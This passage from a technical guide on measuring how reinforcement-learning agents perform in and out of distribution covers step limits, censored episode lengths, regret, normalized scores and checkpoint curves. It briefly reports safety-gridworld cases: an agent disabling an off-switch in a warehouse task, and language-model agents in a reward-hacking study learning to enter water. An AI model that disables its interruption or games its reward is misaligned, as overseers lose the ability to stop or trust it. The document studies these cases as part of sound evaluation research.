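A path-finding program can confirm that a path to the cheese exists in every test maze, but the mouse also needs enough time to follow it. Testers usually set a step limit because a stuck agent would otherwise keep an episode going forever. Changing the limit can change the mean episode length, the mean return and even which of two agents scores higher, without any change in the agents' behavior.

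### Termination and truncation

Termination occurs when the agent reaches a state that ends the episode, as when the mouse touches the cheese or a monster kills the character in CoinRun. Truncation, or a timeout, occurs when the agent runs out of steps. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a library of the same name that gives environments a standard programming interface. After every step, the library returns one true-or-false value for termination and another for truncation. Its predecessor, OpenAI Gym, did not clearly separate the two, so a tester working with older code may have to infer from an episode's length why it ended.

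The termination and truncation values can both be true if the mouse reaches the cheese on the last permitted step. A program that checks for truncation first would count this success as a timeout. The termination value is also true whether the mouse succeeds or dies, so the tester has to log which occurred.

Towers and colleagues use a car race over a fixed number of laps to explain why the difference between termination and truncation matters for the agent's behavior. If crossing the finish line terminates the episode, the car can cross it at a speed that would cause a crash a moment later, because nothing after the line counts. If the end of the last lap only truncates the episode, the agent should drive as though the race continued, which is slightly slower but safer.

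### How training handles the limit

Many training algorithms keep an estimate v(s) of the future reward the agent can expect from each state s. When the agent takes a step from s, receives reward r and arrives in a new state s′, the algorithm moves v(s) towards a target:

y = r, if the episode terminated

y = r + γv(s′), otherwise

The second line bootstraps, meaning it uses one estimate to improve another. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) argue in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that the right target at a timeout depends on whether the time limit is part of the task.

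If the time limit is part of the task, reward after the limit doesn't count, so the target for the last step is r, the reward for that step. A state with one step left is worth less than the same state with 100 steps left, so the agent needs to observe the remaining time. Otherwise, the algorithm gives conflicting targets to states that look identical, and the agent learns an inaccurate average.

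Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a task that has two states, A and B. The agent starts in A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to B for a reward of 1. It can never leave B, and it receives a reward of -1 for every further step there. The best policy is to wait in A and jump on the last step. An agent that sees the remaining time can learn this policy, but an agent without that information can do no better than staying in A for the whole episode, unless the episode has only one step.

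If the time limit is only a convenience, for example to give the agent many different starting positions, the target at a timeout should be r + γv(s′), as it would be if the episode had continued. The agent then learns to act for the long run even though it only experiences short episodes. Pardo and colleagues call this partial-episode bootstrapping.

They compared the two approaches with standard training, which hides the remaining time and treats a timeout as a termination. In a small gridworld, one goal pays 50 and another pays 20, each move costs 1, standing still is free, and episodes last at most three steps. The three methods produced three different policies:

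| Training method | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|
| Standard | Heads for the nearest goal, even when there is too little time to reach it |
| Agent sees the remaining time | Heads for the nearest goal if it can arrive in time, and otherwise stands still |
| Partial-episode bootstrapping | Always heads for the goal that pays 50 |

The grid and the rewards were the same in each case and only the handling of timeouts differed, so a tester who found these three policies might wrongly conclude that the agents had three different goals.

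### Testing with a different limit

A test with a longer limit than training can be fair if the training algorithm handled timeouts correctly. Pardo and colleagues used partial-episode bootstrapping to train an agent to control Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The agent trained on 200-step episodes but learned to hop for at least a million steps. In another of their tasks, a ball pushes a cube to a series of goal positions. Agents trained on 50-step episodes and were tested for 1,000 steps, and bootstrapping again did far better than standard training. A poor result in a longer test may therefore come from how the training code handled timeouts. The tester can check by reading the code or by retraining the agent with the other learning target.

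If an agent has no clock and no memory, it behaves identically up to step 128 whether the limit is 128 or 1,000, given the same random numbers. After step 128 it may meet situations that training never produced. In an ordinary maze nothing changes with time, but in Shah and colleagues' Monster Gridworld the longer limit was itself the OOD change.

If an agent observes the time remaining, changing the time limit may change its behavior from the first step. Pardo and colleagues gave their agents the remaining time, scaled to between −1 and 1. Suppose 1 means 300 steps left in training, −1 means none, and the test allows 1,000 steps. If the tester keeps the old scale, the clock starts at about 5.7, far outside the range the agent has seen. If the tester rescales the clock to the new limit, the values stay within the training range, but 0 now means 500 steps left instead of 150.

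A shorter limit is less of a problem but can still produce unfamiliar observations. An agent trained with a 300-step limit sees "50 steps left" only late in an episode, but in a 50-step test it sees that value at the starting square. As in the earlier example of friction and gravity, the agent encountered both the position and the time left in training, but never together.

A clock that counts elapsed steps instead of remaining ones fails in another way. In the task with states A and B, an agent trained with a limit of 10 steps could learn to jump on step 10. If the test lasts 100 steps, it still jumps on step 10 and then receives a penalty of 1 on each of the remaining 90 steps, so its return is −89 instead of the 1 it would get under its training limit.

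In the more realistic Hopper task, an agent that saw the remaining time in 300-step episodes learned to leap forward just before the end to gain distance. Pardo and colleagues note that it would fall if the simulation continued. A tester who ran the episode longer would record a fall at about step 300 and might call it a capability failure, even though the agent had done what its training rewarded.

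The time limit can also affect how often an agent dies. In another of Pardo and colleagues' tasks, a driver stuck in a queue of cars must reach an exit nine places ahead. Waiting in the queue is safe and moves the car forward half the time. Overtaking works 80 percent of the time but carries a 10 percent risk of a collision. An agent that observes the remaining time overtakes more readily when time is short, so shortening the limit would probably cause more collisions even on the same road.

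For an agent with a clock, the main comparison should use the training limit both in and out of distribution, and a different limit should be a separate test. An agent may still be able to track time when the clock is left out of its observations. Pardo and colleagues point out that other observations, such as the distance covered, can reveal the time, and an agent with memory may be able to count its steps.

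### What the length of an episode can mean

A short episode may end in success or death, while a long one may end in success after a detour, death after many safe steps, or a timeout. An agent may time out because it wanders aimlessly, gets stuck behind an obstacle, or waits where the reward used to be, as the CoinRun agent did when it kept jumping against the end wall.

A timeout can even be the best available outcome. In the gridworld with two goals, the agent that stood still because it could not arrive in time was acting optimally. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a warehouse in which one square has a 50 percent chance of switching the agent off until the episode ends. The agent can prevent this by taking a longer route over a button, but the designers want it to ignore the button. An agent that behaves as intended will time out in about half of its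 episodes, while one that disables the switch will almost never time out.

In some environments, every episode has the same length, so length can't distinguish one agent's behavior from another's. In a boat race from the same collection, every episode lasts 100 steps, and the agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow square in the right direction. An agent that completes laps and one that moves back and forth over a single arrow can earn the same reward, so telling them apart requires a record of where they went.

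### The same behaviour under two limits

Suppose a tester runs the mouse on 100 ID mazes and 100 OOD mazes with a limit of 128 steps. In distribution, it reaches the cheese 98 times, in 15 steps on average, and times out twice. Out of distribution, it reaches the cheese 40 times, in 12 steps on average, and times out 60 times. If s is the success rate, m the mean length of successful episodes and L the limit, the mean length of all episodes is

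sm + (1 − s)L

This gives 17.3 steps in distribution and 81.6 out of distribution. Suppose the tester raises the limit to 1,000 steps and the timed-out episodes still never succeed. The reward is 1 for the cheese, minus 0.01 for every step.

| | ID, limit 128 | OOD, limit 128 | ID, limit 1,000 | OOD, limit 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 98% | 40% | 98% | 40% |
| Mean length of successes | 15 | 12 | 15 | 12 |
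| Mean length of all episodes | 17.3 | 81.6 | 34.7 | 604.8 |
| Mean return | 0.81 | −0.42 | 0.63 | −5.65 |

The mouse solves the same mazes by the same routes under both limits, but its OOD episodes are on average 4.7 times as long as its ID episodes under the shorter limit and 17 times as long under the longer one. The gap in mean return grows from 1.22 to 6.28. Because 60% of OOD episodes and 2% of ID episodes time out, each step added to the limit adds 0.6 steps to the mean OOD episode length and 0.02 steps to the mean ID length. A tester could therefore make the gap in return as large as they liked by raising the limit.

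Successful episodes are shorter out of distribution (12 steps against 15), probably because the mouse found the cheese only when the cheese was close, rather than because it became more efficient. To check this, the tester can divide the length of each successful episode by the length of the shortest possible route in that maze. If the shortest routes averaged 14 steps in the 98 solved ID mazes and 8 steps in the 40 solved OOD mazes, the mouse walked about 7 percent further than necessary in distribution and 50 percent further out of distribution.

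### When a quick death outscores survival

Where an agent can die, a penalty for each step can make dying the better result. In *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments*, Leike, Krakovna and Orseau (2017) tested agents in a "lava world", where an agent must walk around lava to reach a goal. In training, the shortest route runs right beside the lava. In the test, the lava shifts by one row and can block that route, so the agent has to take a slightly longer one.

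The paper gives a reward of 50 for the goal, a cost of 1 per step and a limit of 100 steps. The penalty for lava is in the program code: in DeepMind's *ai safety gridworlds*, stepping on lava costs 50 and ends the episode. An agent that walks into the lava on its second step therefore scores −52, and one that avoids the lava for the whole episode without finding the goal scores −100. In general, a death on step t scores higher than survival to the limit L whenever

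t + 50 < L

With a limit of 100 steps, dying before step 50 scores higher than surviving until the limit. Other researchers have used the same rewards with different limits. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, rewrote the gridworlds as text and allowed 50 steps. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) allowed 1,000 steps in its own small gridworlds.

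| Step limit | Lava on step 2 | Survival without reaching the goal | Which scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −52 | −50 | Survival |
| 100 | −52 | −100 | Death |
| 1,000 | −52 | −1,000 | Death |

This makes the published returns hard to interpret. Leike and colleagues' Rainbow and A2C agents averaged −72.5 and −78.5 in the test version of the lava world. They report that the agents sometimes ran straight at the lava and sometimes bumped into the same wall for an entire episode. A mean of about −72.5 could come from 57 percent early deaths and 43 percent timeouts, or equally from 10 percent successes (at a score of 40), 28 percent early deaths and 62 percent timeouts. If an agent learned to avoid the lava but still couldn't find the way round, its score would get worse.

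With a limit of 50 steps, death and survival are almost impossible to tell apart by score. Before any training in the gridworlds, two of the small language models that Çağatan and Zhao tested in the lava world averaged −52.00, the score for entering the lava on the second step. An agent that only bumped into a wall would have scored −50.

The same effect can distort training. In another of the gridworlds, the agent must cross an island without entering the water. Entering it ends the episode, but in DeepMind's code the 50-point penalty for doing so counts only towards a hidden safety score. The agent loses a point per step, so one that enters the water on its third step receives −3, while one that wanders for 50 steps receives −50. Çağatan and Zhao trained language models of four sizes in this environment, and the three smaller ones learned to head for the water. Çağatan and Zhao think the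 models mistook water for the goal, perhaps because both end the episode, and that the step penalty then reinforced the mistake. In one training run, the largest model learned to reach the goal.

A different reward rule can prevent a quick death from outscoring survival. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) uses 5×5 grids with one lava square and a 50-step limit. An agent scores 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for entering lava and 0 for timing out, so surviving scores higher than dying whatever the step limit. The paper also reports the share of levels solved separately from the share that end in lava.

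MiniGrid, a widely used collection of gridworlds, treats death and timeouts alike. According to *Avoidance Learning Using Observational Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a success in MiniGrid earns 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / step limit), and both lava and a timeout earn 0. MiniGrid includes its own lava world, and Farama Foundation's *Dist Shift* describes two variants of it, one for training and one for testing. The same pair of levels can thus give different rankings depending on the software:

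| Reward rule | Success | Death | Timeout | Effect of a higher limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's lava world | 50 − steps | −50 − steps | −limit | Timeouts score less |
| MiniGrid | 1 − 0.9 × steps / limit | 0 | 0 | Successes score more |
| Five-by-five lava grids | 1 | −1 | 0 | None |

Under MiniGrid's rule, raising the limit from 128 to 1,000 in the mouse example would increase the mean OOD score from 0.37 to 0.40. Under the rule with a penalty per step, the same change lowered it from −0.42 to −5.65. MiniGrid also gives larger environments higher limits by default. An agent that takes a 30-step route earns 0.73 when the limit is 100 and 0.93 when it is 400, so it could appear to improve just because the tester moved it to a bigger maze.

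### Counting steps instead of episodes

Some tests run each level for a fixed number of steps and start a new episode whenever one ends. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, for example, used 512 steps per level in gridworlds with a limit of 128 steps per episode. This is convenient because every level takes the same computing time, but levels that the agent solves quickly contribute more episodes.

If an agent always solves one level in 16 steps and always times out at 128 steps in another, running it for 512 steps in each level produces 32 successes and 4 timeouts. Pooling the episodes gives a success rate of 32/36, or 89 percent, although the agent fails one of the two levels. Calculating the success rate for each level and then averaging the two gives the correct figure of 50 percent. If the failures were quick deaths instead of timeouts, pooling would give them too much weight.

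Discarding an unfinished last episode causes a related bias, which averaging within levels doesn't remove. Suppose an agent is equally likely to succeed in 16 steps or time out at 128, and the tester runs it for a total of 128 steps. A timeout then counts only if it happens in the first episode, because fewer than 128 steps remain after a success. On average, the tester records about two successes for every timeout, which gives a pooled success rate of about 67 percent instead of 50. A larger step budget reduces this bias.

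Running many copies of an environment in parallel can cause the same problem. If 256 copies start together, this agent will succeed in about 128 of them at step 16, and none can time out before step 128. A tester who stops after the first 100 episodes to finish will therefore probably see only successes. The tester should decide in advance how many episodes each copy will run, and wait for all of them to end.

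### Choosing the limit

The same limit should apply to both settings, and it should be based on the harder one. To set it, the tester can compute the shortest solution of every level in both settings and multiply the longest by a margin for detours. If the longest is 30 steps in the ID mazes and 45 in the OOD mazes, a margin of four gives a limit of 180 steps. A limit based only on the ID mazes, such as 40 steps, would make some of the OOD mazes impossible. A higher limit for the OOD mazes would give the agent more time to find the cheese by accident in those mazes.

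The right margin depends on the agent. The tester can run a pilot with a very high limit and, for each setting, plot the share of episodes solved by each step. A good limit lies well beyond the point where both curves flatten. For an agent without a clock, the pilot also gives the success rate under every shorter limit, because a shorter limit doesn't change what happens before it is reached.

For some simple agents, the tester can prove that a limit is long enough. One example is a mouse that has no memory or clock, always makes the same move when it sees the same image, and lives in a maze where nothing else moves. If it ever returns to a square, it will repeat the same loop forever. An 11 by 11 maze has at most 121 squares, so a mouse that has not found the cheese after 120 moves never will. This argument fails for agents that choose their moves partly at random, as many trained agents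 do, so the test report should state how the agent chose its actions.

A very high step limit would hide an agent's lack of skill, because an agent that wanders at random will find the cheese eventually. If it has a 1 in 300 chance of reaching the cheese on each step, it succeeds in 35 percent of episodes with a limit of 128 steps and in 96 percent with a limit of 1,000.

Repeating the test with a longer limit helps show why an agent timed out. If many timeouts turn into successes, the agent was slow or wandering. If hardly any do, it was probably stuck or waiting somewhere, and checking where it spent the extra steps will usually show which. The tester should choose both limits before seeing the results and use the shorter one for the main comparison.

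When the score is a discounted return, the discount factor also helps to determine the limit. Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization*, needed accurate returns for simulated robots whose episodes normally stop at a limit L. They let each episode continue to a later step

L_ext = L + ln(τ(1 − γ)/r_max) / ln γ

rounded up to a whole number. Here r_max is the largest possible reward in one step, ignoring its sign, and τ is the largest acceptable error in the return from any state before L. With γ = 0.99, r_max = 1 and τ = 0.1, the episode must run for 688 extra steps.

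The calculation is simpler for the mouse because it can earn a reward only once. Cheese found after step L adds at most γ^L to its return. With γ = 0.99, this bound is 0.28 at a limit of 128 steps, so ending the episode there could still matter. The bound falls below 0.01 at step 459.

### Reporting lengths that the limit cut short

If the mouse times out at step 128, the tester knows only that it would have needed more than 128 steps, if it could have succeeded at all. The recorded length is a lower bound, which statisticians call a censored value, and treating it as exact makes the agent look faster than it is. A report should therefore describe the mean of 81.6 steps in the example as the mean number of steps the mouse used when allowed at most 128, not as the mean time it needs to find the cheese.

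The median is often more informative. In distribution, only two of the 100 episodes timed out, so the tester knows the exact median time to reach the cheese, and a longer limit would not change it. Out of distribution, 60 timed out, so the tester knows only that the median is more than 128 steps.

Deaths need different treatment, because a dead agent would not have succeeded later. Standard methods for censored data assume that an episode cut short would have continued like the rest. Suppose 50 of 100 agents die on step 5 and the other 50 reach the goal on step 10. Treating the deaths as censored would give an estimated success rate of 100 percent by step 10. Keeping all 100 episodes in the denominator gives the correct curve, which levels off at 50 percent.

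Most of these problems disappear if the tester reports the step limit and the lengths of episodes that end in success or death, along with the outcome counts, for each setting. Readers can then calculate the mean episode length or the mean return under another reward rule, and see whether a difference between the two settings comes from slower successes or more timeouts.

### Should reaching the proxy end the episode?

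When a test is meant to reveal a wrong goal, the tester must also decide whether the episode ends when the agent reaches the proxy. Suppose that in 50 of the 60 OOD timeouts the mouse reached the corner, on step 14 on average, and stayed there. In the other ten it wandered elsewhere, and in the 40 successful episodes it never passed through the corner. If reaching the corner ended the episode, the mean OOD length would drop from 81.6 to 24.6 steps. That is close to the ID mean of 17.3, so a tester who compared only lengths might conclude that moving the cheese had made little difference.

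Ending the episode at the proxy records clearly which object the mouse reached first, saves computing time, and prevents the mouse from finding the cheese by accident after it has visited the corner. However, it also makes a mouse that would visit the corner out of habit and then fetch the cheese look the same as one that doesn't want the cheese at all.

An agent's route to the proxy is better evidence of its goal than its behaviour after arriving. If the cheese was in the corner in every training maze, every successful episode ended as soon as the mouse got there. The mouse has never been in the corner with time left and no cheese, so this situation is new to it in testing. It might stay because the corner is its goal, or because it never learned what to do there.

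In most cases, the tester can let the episode continue after the agent reaches the proxy and log the step on which it first does so. The tester can then calculate what the results would have been if the episode had ended there, and can also see what the agent does next. The exception is an environment in which reaching the proxy ended episodes during training, even without the true goal, as touching the dish did in Cheese on a Dish. The test should keep that ending, because letting the mouse carry on would change the termination rule as well as the position of the cheese.

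## How can scores from two different environments be put on one scale?

An agent that plays perfectly in both settings can still get different ID and OOD scores, because the best possible score may not be the same. Suppose the mouse lives on an open grid 13 squares wide. In training the cheese is always in the top left corner, and in the test it is on a random square. The cheese is closer on average in the test, because a random starting square is about 12 steps from the corner but only about 8.7 steps from another random square.

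If the shortest route to the cheese takes d steps and the reward for reaching it is 1, the best achievable return is

max_π R(π, c) = γ^(d−1)

The exponent is d − 1 because a reward on the first step is not discounted. With γ = 0.99, averaging this formula over all positions gives 0.896 for cheese in the corner and 0.927 for cheese on a random square. A perfect mouse therefore scores 0.031 higher out of distribution, so a mouse that scores the same in both settings is further from perfect out of distribution.

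The effect of distance depends on the discount factor. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* uses 0.999, which would give maxima of 0.989 and 0.992 on the open grid. Irpan and Song note that researchers commonly measure performance with γ = 1, even if they discounted rewards in training. Both maxima are then 1, but a mouse that takes twice as many steps as necessary also scores 1. Adding a penalty for each step makes the maxima depend on distance again.

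### Regret and the normalized score

There are two common ways to correct for a difference in the best possible score. Write J for the agent's mean return in a setting, U for the best possible mean return there (the ceiling) and L for the mean return of some unskilled policy (the floor). Then

regret = U − J

normalized score = (J − L) / (U − L)

A normalized score of 0 means the agent only matched the floor, and 1 means it reached the ceiling. The table applies both measures to a mouse on the open grid. The returns for the agent and the random policy are invented, but a random policy would find a corner less often than most other squares, because a corner has only two neighbours.

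| | ID, cheese in corner | OOD, cheese anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's mean return | 0.850 | 0.860 |
| Best possible | 0.896 | 0.927 |
| Random policy | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Regret | 0.046 | 0.067 |
| Normalized score | 0.94 | 0.91 |

The mouse earns a slightly higher raw return when the cheese moves, but its regret rises by almost half and its normalized score falls by 0.03.

Regret and the normalized score can also lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose the range from floor to ceiling is 0.8 in distribution and 0.2 out of distribution, and the agent's regret is 0.10 and 0.05 respectively. Its normalized score falls from 0.875 to 0.75, although it loses less reward out of distribution. Regret is the better measure if the tester cares about lost reward, and the normalized score is better if the tester wants to know how much of the available improvement over an unskilled policy the agent achieved.

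### Finding the ceiling and the floor

In a simple maze, a program can calculate the highest possible return exactly. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* uses a standard algorithm to find the shortest distance between every pair of squares. If the cheese is unreachable, the algorithm treats it as infinitely far away, so the highest possible return is zero. In Cheese on a Dish, the program also has to treat a dish separate from the cheese as a wall, because touching the dish ends the episode.

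Keys and Chests took more work because the best order of collection depends on the layout. With 3 keys and 10 chests, a mouse can open three chests. There are 6 orders for the keys, 720 ordered choices of three chests, and 5 ways to interleave them so that the mouse always has a key when it reaches a chest. The program tried all 21,600 combinations for each level and kept the highest return. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) points out that exact regret requires the optimal policy for every level, which is intractable in all but the simplest tasks.

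An exact solver can also set the ceiling too high if it uses information that the agent lacks. Suppose a reward of 1 lies at the end of one of two corridors with equal probability, and the agent can't see which and has time to try only one. The solver always gets 1, but no agent can average more than 0.5. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* gives a formula that separates the two sources of regret:

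mean regret = (best mean return available to the agent − agent's mean return) + irreducible regret

An agent that averages 0.4 in the corridors has a regret of 0.6, of which 0.5 is irreducible. If the reward is visible in the ID setting and hidden in the OOD setting, the irreducible regret appears only in the OOD result and looks like a failure to generalize. The fair ceiling is then the score of the best policy available to the agent, as it is with hidden physical parameters.

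When no solver exists, the ceiling can be the score of the second agent from the earlier control for difficulty, which is trained directly on the OOD levels. This agent can have the same network and observations as the original agent, so its score is a more realistic target than a solver's. If it learns badly, the original agent may get a normalized score above 1.

A reference agent is also reliable only in the setting it trained on. In Keys and Chests, agents trained only on levels with many keys and few chests did not match the other agents' high returns on levels with few keys. The tester therefore needs one reference agent for each setting, both trained with similar effort.

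A random policy is the usual floor because it is easy to run in any environment. Its score depends on the step limit, so the tester must measure it under the same limit as the agent. An agent can still score below random. Shah and colleagues' agent scored far below it by following the anti-expert, which would give a negative normalized score. A random policy's score can also be too low to be informative. In CoinRun, the trained agent that could not see the coin is a better floor for testing whether an agent pursues the coin.

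Human scores can set the top of the scale in games that no program can solve. Atari researchers often give a typical human player a score of 1 and a random policy a score of 0. An agent can score above 1 because people don't play optimally. Its scaled score also depends on which people played and how long they practised. For a paired test, people must play both versions, as they did in Blüml and colleagues' study of altered Atari games.

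Some studies use the methods they compare as reference points. In *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026) compared 14 ways of choosing training terrain for five simulated four-legged robots. To combine results across robots, they gave the worst method on each robot a score of 0 and the best a score of 1. On random terrain at a quarter of full difficulty, success rates ranged from 24.6 to 64.0 percent on the robot Go1 and from 14.1 to 17.9 percent on Spot. One percentage point therefore changes the score about ten times as much on Spot as on Go1. The best method on Spot gets a score of 1 even though the robot fails more than four times in five. This scale is useful for ranking methods, but it doesn't measure how far an agent is from the best possible performance, and adding a fifteenth method could change all the scores.

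### Differences and ratios

Which of two agents looks more fragile can depend on how their scores are compared. Suppose agent A's success rate falls from 90 percent in distribution to 60 percent out of distribution, and agent B's falls from 30 to 10 percent. A looks more fragile if we subtract, because it loses 30 points and B loses 20. If we divide instead, B looks more fragile, because it keeps only one third of its successes while A keeps two thirds. Dividing failure rates makes A look worse again, since its rate quadruples from 10 to 40 percent while B's rises from 70 to 90 percent. The tester should report both success rates for each agent so that readers can calculate whichever comparison they need.

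Ratios of returns also change when a constant is added to every return. If each episode earns a bonus of 10, an agent whose return fell from 0.8 to 0.4 now goes from 10.8 to 10.4, and the ratio changes from 50 percent to 96 percent. The difference is still 0.4, and regret and the normalized score don't change either, because the bonus cancels out. A ratio may have no sensible meaning when returns are negative, which is common when each step has a penalty.

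Testing two agents on the same pair of environments can make a common scale less necessary. Gilewicz and colleagues compared two training methods on the Go1 robot, one that used only easy terrain and one that raised the difficulty as the robot improved. The methods' success rates were almost equal on random terrain, at 61.6 and 62.3 percent. On a separate set of stairs, slopes, trenches and other structured terrain, the rates were 38.6 and 45.8 percent. We can't learn much from either drop alone, because the structured terrain may be harder. But both agents took the same two tests and scored almost equally on the random terrain, so greater difficulty alone cannot explain why the success rate fell 6.5 percentage points more with the easy-terrain method.

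### Mazes that no policy can solve

An unsolvable maze gives every policy a return of zero, which lowers the highest possible mean return. Suppose walls cut off the cheese in 18 of 256 test mazes, and the tester counts successes without discounting. A perfect mouse then scores 0.93. A mouse that solves 190 mazes scores 0.74 on the full set, but 0.80 on the 238 solvable mazes.

With a floor of zero, removing the unsolvable mazes leaves the normalized score at 0.80, because those mazes lower the agent's mean and the ceiling by the same proportion. Removing them does change mean regret, which is 0.19 on the full set and 0.20 on the solvable mazes. Each unsolvable maze has a regret of zero, so the setting with more of them will appear to have less regret.

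The share of unsolvable mazes can differ between settings even if the wall generator is the same. In the gridworlds where each square has a 25 percent chance of being a wall, cheese in a corner is unreachable in at least 1 of 16 mazes, because both squares next to it are walls. Cheese on an interior square has four neighbours, which are all walls in only 1 of 256 mazes. Other arrangements of walls can also cut off the cheese, but the ID mazes, which have the cheese in the corner, are probably unsolvable more often than the OOD mazes.

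The simplest remedy is to use a path-finding program to remove unsolvable mazes from both settings, and to report the share removed from each. If that share is large, the remaining mazes may be much easier than the original set. When comparing two versions of the same maze, the tester should remove both if either is unsolvable.

Without a solver, it can be hard to tell impossible levels from difficult ones. On terrain at full difficulty, none of the methods Gilewicz and colleagues tested solved more than 5.0 percent of levels on three of the robots. They used terrain at a quarter of that difficulty for their main results. Another option is to count a level as solvable if at least one of several trained agents succeeds on it. This leaves out levels that are possible but too hard for all the agents, so the agents will look closer to the ceiling than they are.

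### Scores on the worst levels

A mean can hide a group of levels on which the agent usually fails, as it did for the agent Déletang and colleagues trained with its reward in the southern quadrant. They knew how to divide the levels, but Rutherford and colleagues developed a test that finds the weak spots without such a division.

Rutherford and colleagues sample 10,000 random levels, all solvable, and run the agent for ten episodes on each. They select the levels with the lowest success rates, for example the worst 1 percent, and run the agent on these levels again. The score is the mean success rate in the second run. Statisticians call this kind of average over the worst cases the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. Rutherford and colleagues prefer this score to the usual test on a few hand-designed levels, because those levels are chosen arbitrarily.

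The second run is necessary because some levels look bad only through bad luck. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 0.5 on every level, and the tester runs four episodes on each. By chance, the agent fails all four on 6.25 percent of levels and succeeds exactly once on another 25 percent. The worst quarter includes all of the first group and part of the second, so its average measured success rate is 0.19, which is also the figure Gilewicz and colleagues give for this case. They run every level twice, use the first run to choose the worst levels and the second to score them, then swap the two runs and repeat. More episodes reduce the bias but may not remove it. With ten episodes per level and no second run, the worst 1 percent would still have a measured success rate of 0.09.

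Rutherford and colleagues used their test to compare methods of choosing training levels. Their own method chooses levels with a high p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on the level, so it favors levels the agent solves about half the time. In a simulated robot navigation task, all the methods had similar mean success rates over all levels, but theirs did better on the worst ones. In Minigrid mazes with 60 walls, most methods did about equally well on the hand-designed levels, but theirs again did better on the worst sampled levels. With at most 30 walls, the methods were very similar even on the worst levels, so the test separates agents only if the level distribution includes some difficult levels.

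*An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) applied the same test to a new training method that adjusts how often each level appears. In Minigrid, where the exact regret is available, the version that favoured high-regret levels did much better on the worst levels than any other method, including the one from *No Regrets*. This is broadly consistent with the earlier results, since Rutherford and colleagues had also found that exact regret worked well in their navigation task. They criticised the usual estimates of regret for mostly tracking the agent's success rate and so favouring levels it has already mastered.

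For an ID/OOD comparison, the tester can calculate a worst-level score in each setting, but the two scores will usually come from different levels. A fall from 0.60 to 0.20 shows that the agent's worst-level performance is lower out of distribution, but not that the change harmed the agent on any particular level. If the score is a discounted return, the tester should also choose the worst levels by regret, because the levels with the lowest returns may just be the ones where the cheese is farthest away.

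### Comparing matched levels

To find out how the change affects individual levels, the tester can run the agent on two versions of each level, as in the seven-step procedure for building a clean pair. How much precision this pairing adds depends on whether the same levels tend to be hard in both settings. If σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the agent's return across levels in the two settings, and ρ is the correlation between the two returns in a pair, the variance of the mean difference over n pairs is

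(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂) / n

With separate samples, the last term in the brackets is zero. If the two standard deviations are equal and ρ is 0.8, matching cuts the variance by 80 percent, so 500 pairs give as precise an estimate as 2,500 separate levels in each setting.

Matching does not help if the two versions share little that affects the score. On the open grid, each pair has the same starting square. The ID route is short from a start near the top left corner and long from one near the opposite corner, but both starts are equally far from a random square on average. These effects cancel over the whole grid, so the length of the ID route is almost uncorrelated with the distance to a random square, and matching raw returns gains almost nothing.

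Comparing regret within each pair solves this problem. Suppose the cheese is 3 steps away in one version and 15 in the other, and the mouse takes the shortest route both times. With γ = 0.99, its returns are 0.980 and 0.869, but its regret is zero in both. If it takes four unnecessary steps in the second version, its return falls to 0.835 and its regret rises to 0.034. For a perfect mouse on the open grid, the difference in raw return varies across pairs with a standard deviation of about 0.06, while the difference in regret is always zero.

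Gilewicz and colleagues built matched levels by scaling the same 2,048 random terrains to a quarter and to half of full difficulty. A tester can therefore compare an agent's success on each terrain at the two difficulties. Their full-difficulty levels come from a separate random draw, so a tester can compare only average success between those levels and the others.

Gilewicz and colleagues also compare training methods level by level, and the same calculations work for one agent in two settings. They count the levels on which each method does better, then average the absolute difference between the methods across levels. They compare this average with the one that two identical policies would produce by chance. For example, on levels that a policy solves half the time, two sets of 40 episodes would differ by about 9 percentage points on average by chance. Suppose moving the cheese leaves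 a mouse's mean success rate the same but changes its success rate on individual mazes by 20 points on average. The move has then probably helped in some mazes and hurt in others, and the tester can look for what the mazes in each group have in common.

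## How should reward curves from the two settings be read?

An ID score and an OOD score describe an agent at one point in training. Plotting both throughout training can show when they began to differ and help narrow down why. Researchers use "reward curve" for three different plots, but only one suits this comparison.

### Training logs, checkpoint curves and deployment curves

A training log records the agent's return in each episode while it learns, usually averaged over the last hundred or so episodes. A checkpoint curve shows the scores of checkpoints, which are copies of the agent saved during training that the tester freezes and tests separately. A deployment curve shows how one trained agent performs over successive episodes, often while its surroundings change.

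*Let's Play Again* (2019), a study of Atari agents, notes that researchers report scores either from learning curves or from episodes played after training. If the mouse's training log ends at 0.95 and its OOD score is 0.40, the two scores differ in how they were measured as well as in the environment.

During training, the agent makes some moves at random to explore. Suppose 5 percent of its moves are random, and a quarter of random moves beside a lava pool lead into the lava. An agent that takes ten steps along the edge will then die in about 12 percent of episodes. With 0.1 percent random moves, it will die in only 0.25 percent. Both rates occur in practice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) reports that the code for one Atari algorithm used 5 percent random moves even in evaluation, where the standard is 0.1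 percent.

A training log also averages over many versions of the policy. If the success rate rose steadily from 50 to 70 percent over the last hundred episodes, the log shows 60 percent, although the current agent succeeds 70 percent of the time.

Finally, the log records reward on the training levels. If there are only 500 of them, that reward includes any gain from memorising them. If an adversary chooses the levels with the most regret, the logged reward may stay flat while the agent improves, because the levels keep getting harder. Exploration and averaging usually lower the logged reward relative to the agent's real ID score, while memorisation raises it, so the tester can't be sure whether the log is too high or too low.

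### Drawing the checkpoint curves

Checkpoint curves avoid these problems if the tester treats both settings alike:

1. Save the agent's weights at fixed intervals, such as every 5 million steps, in every training run.
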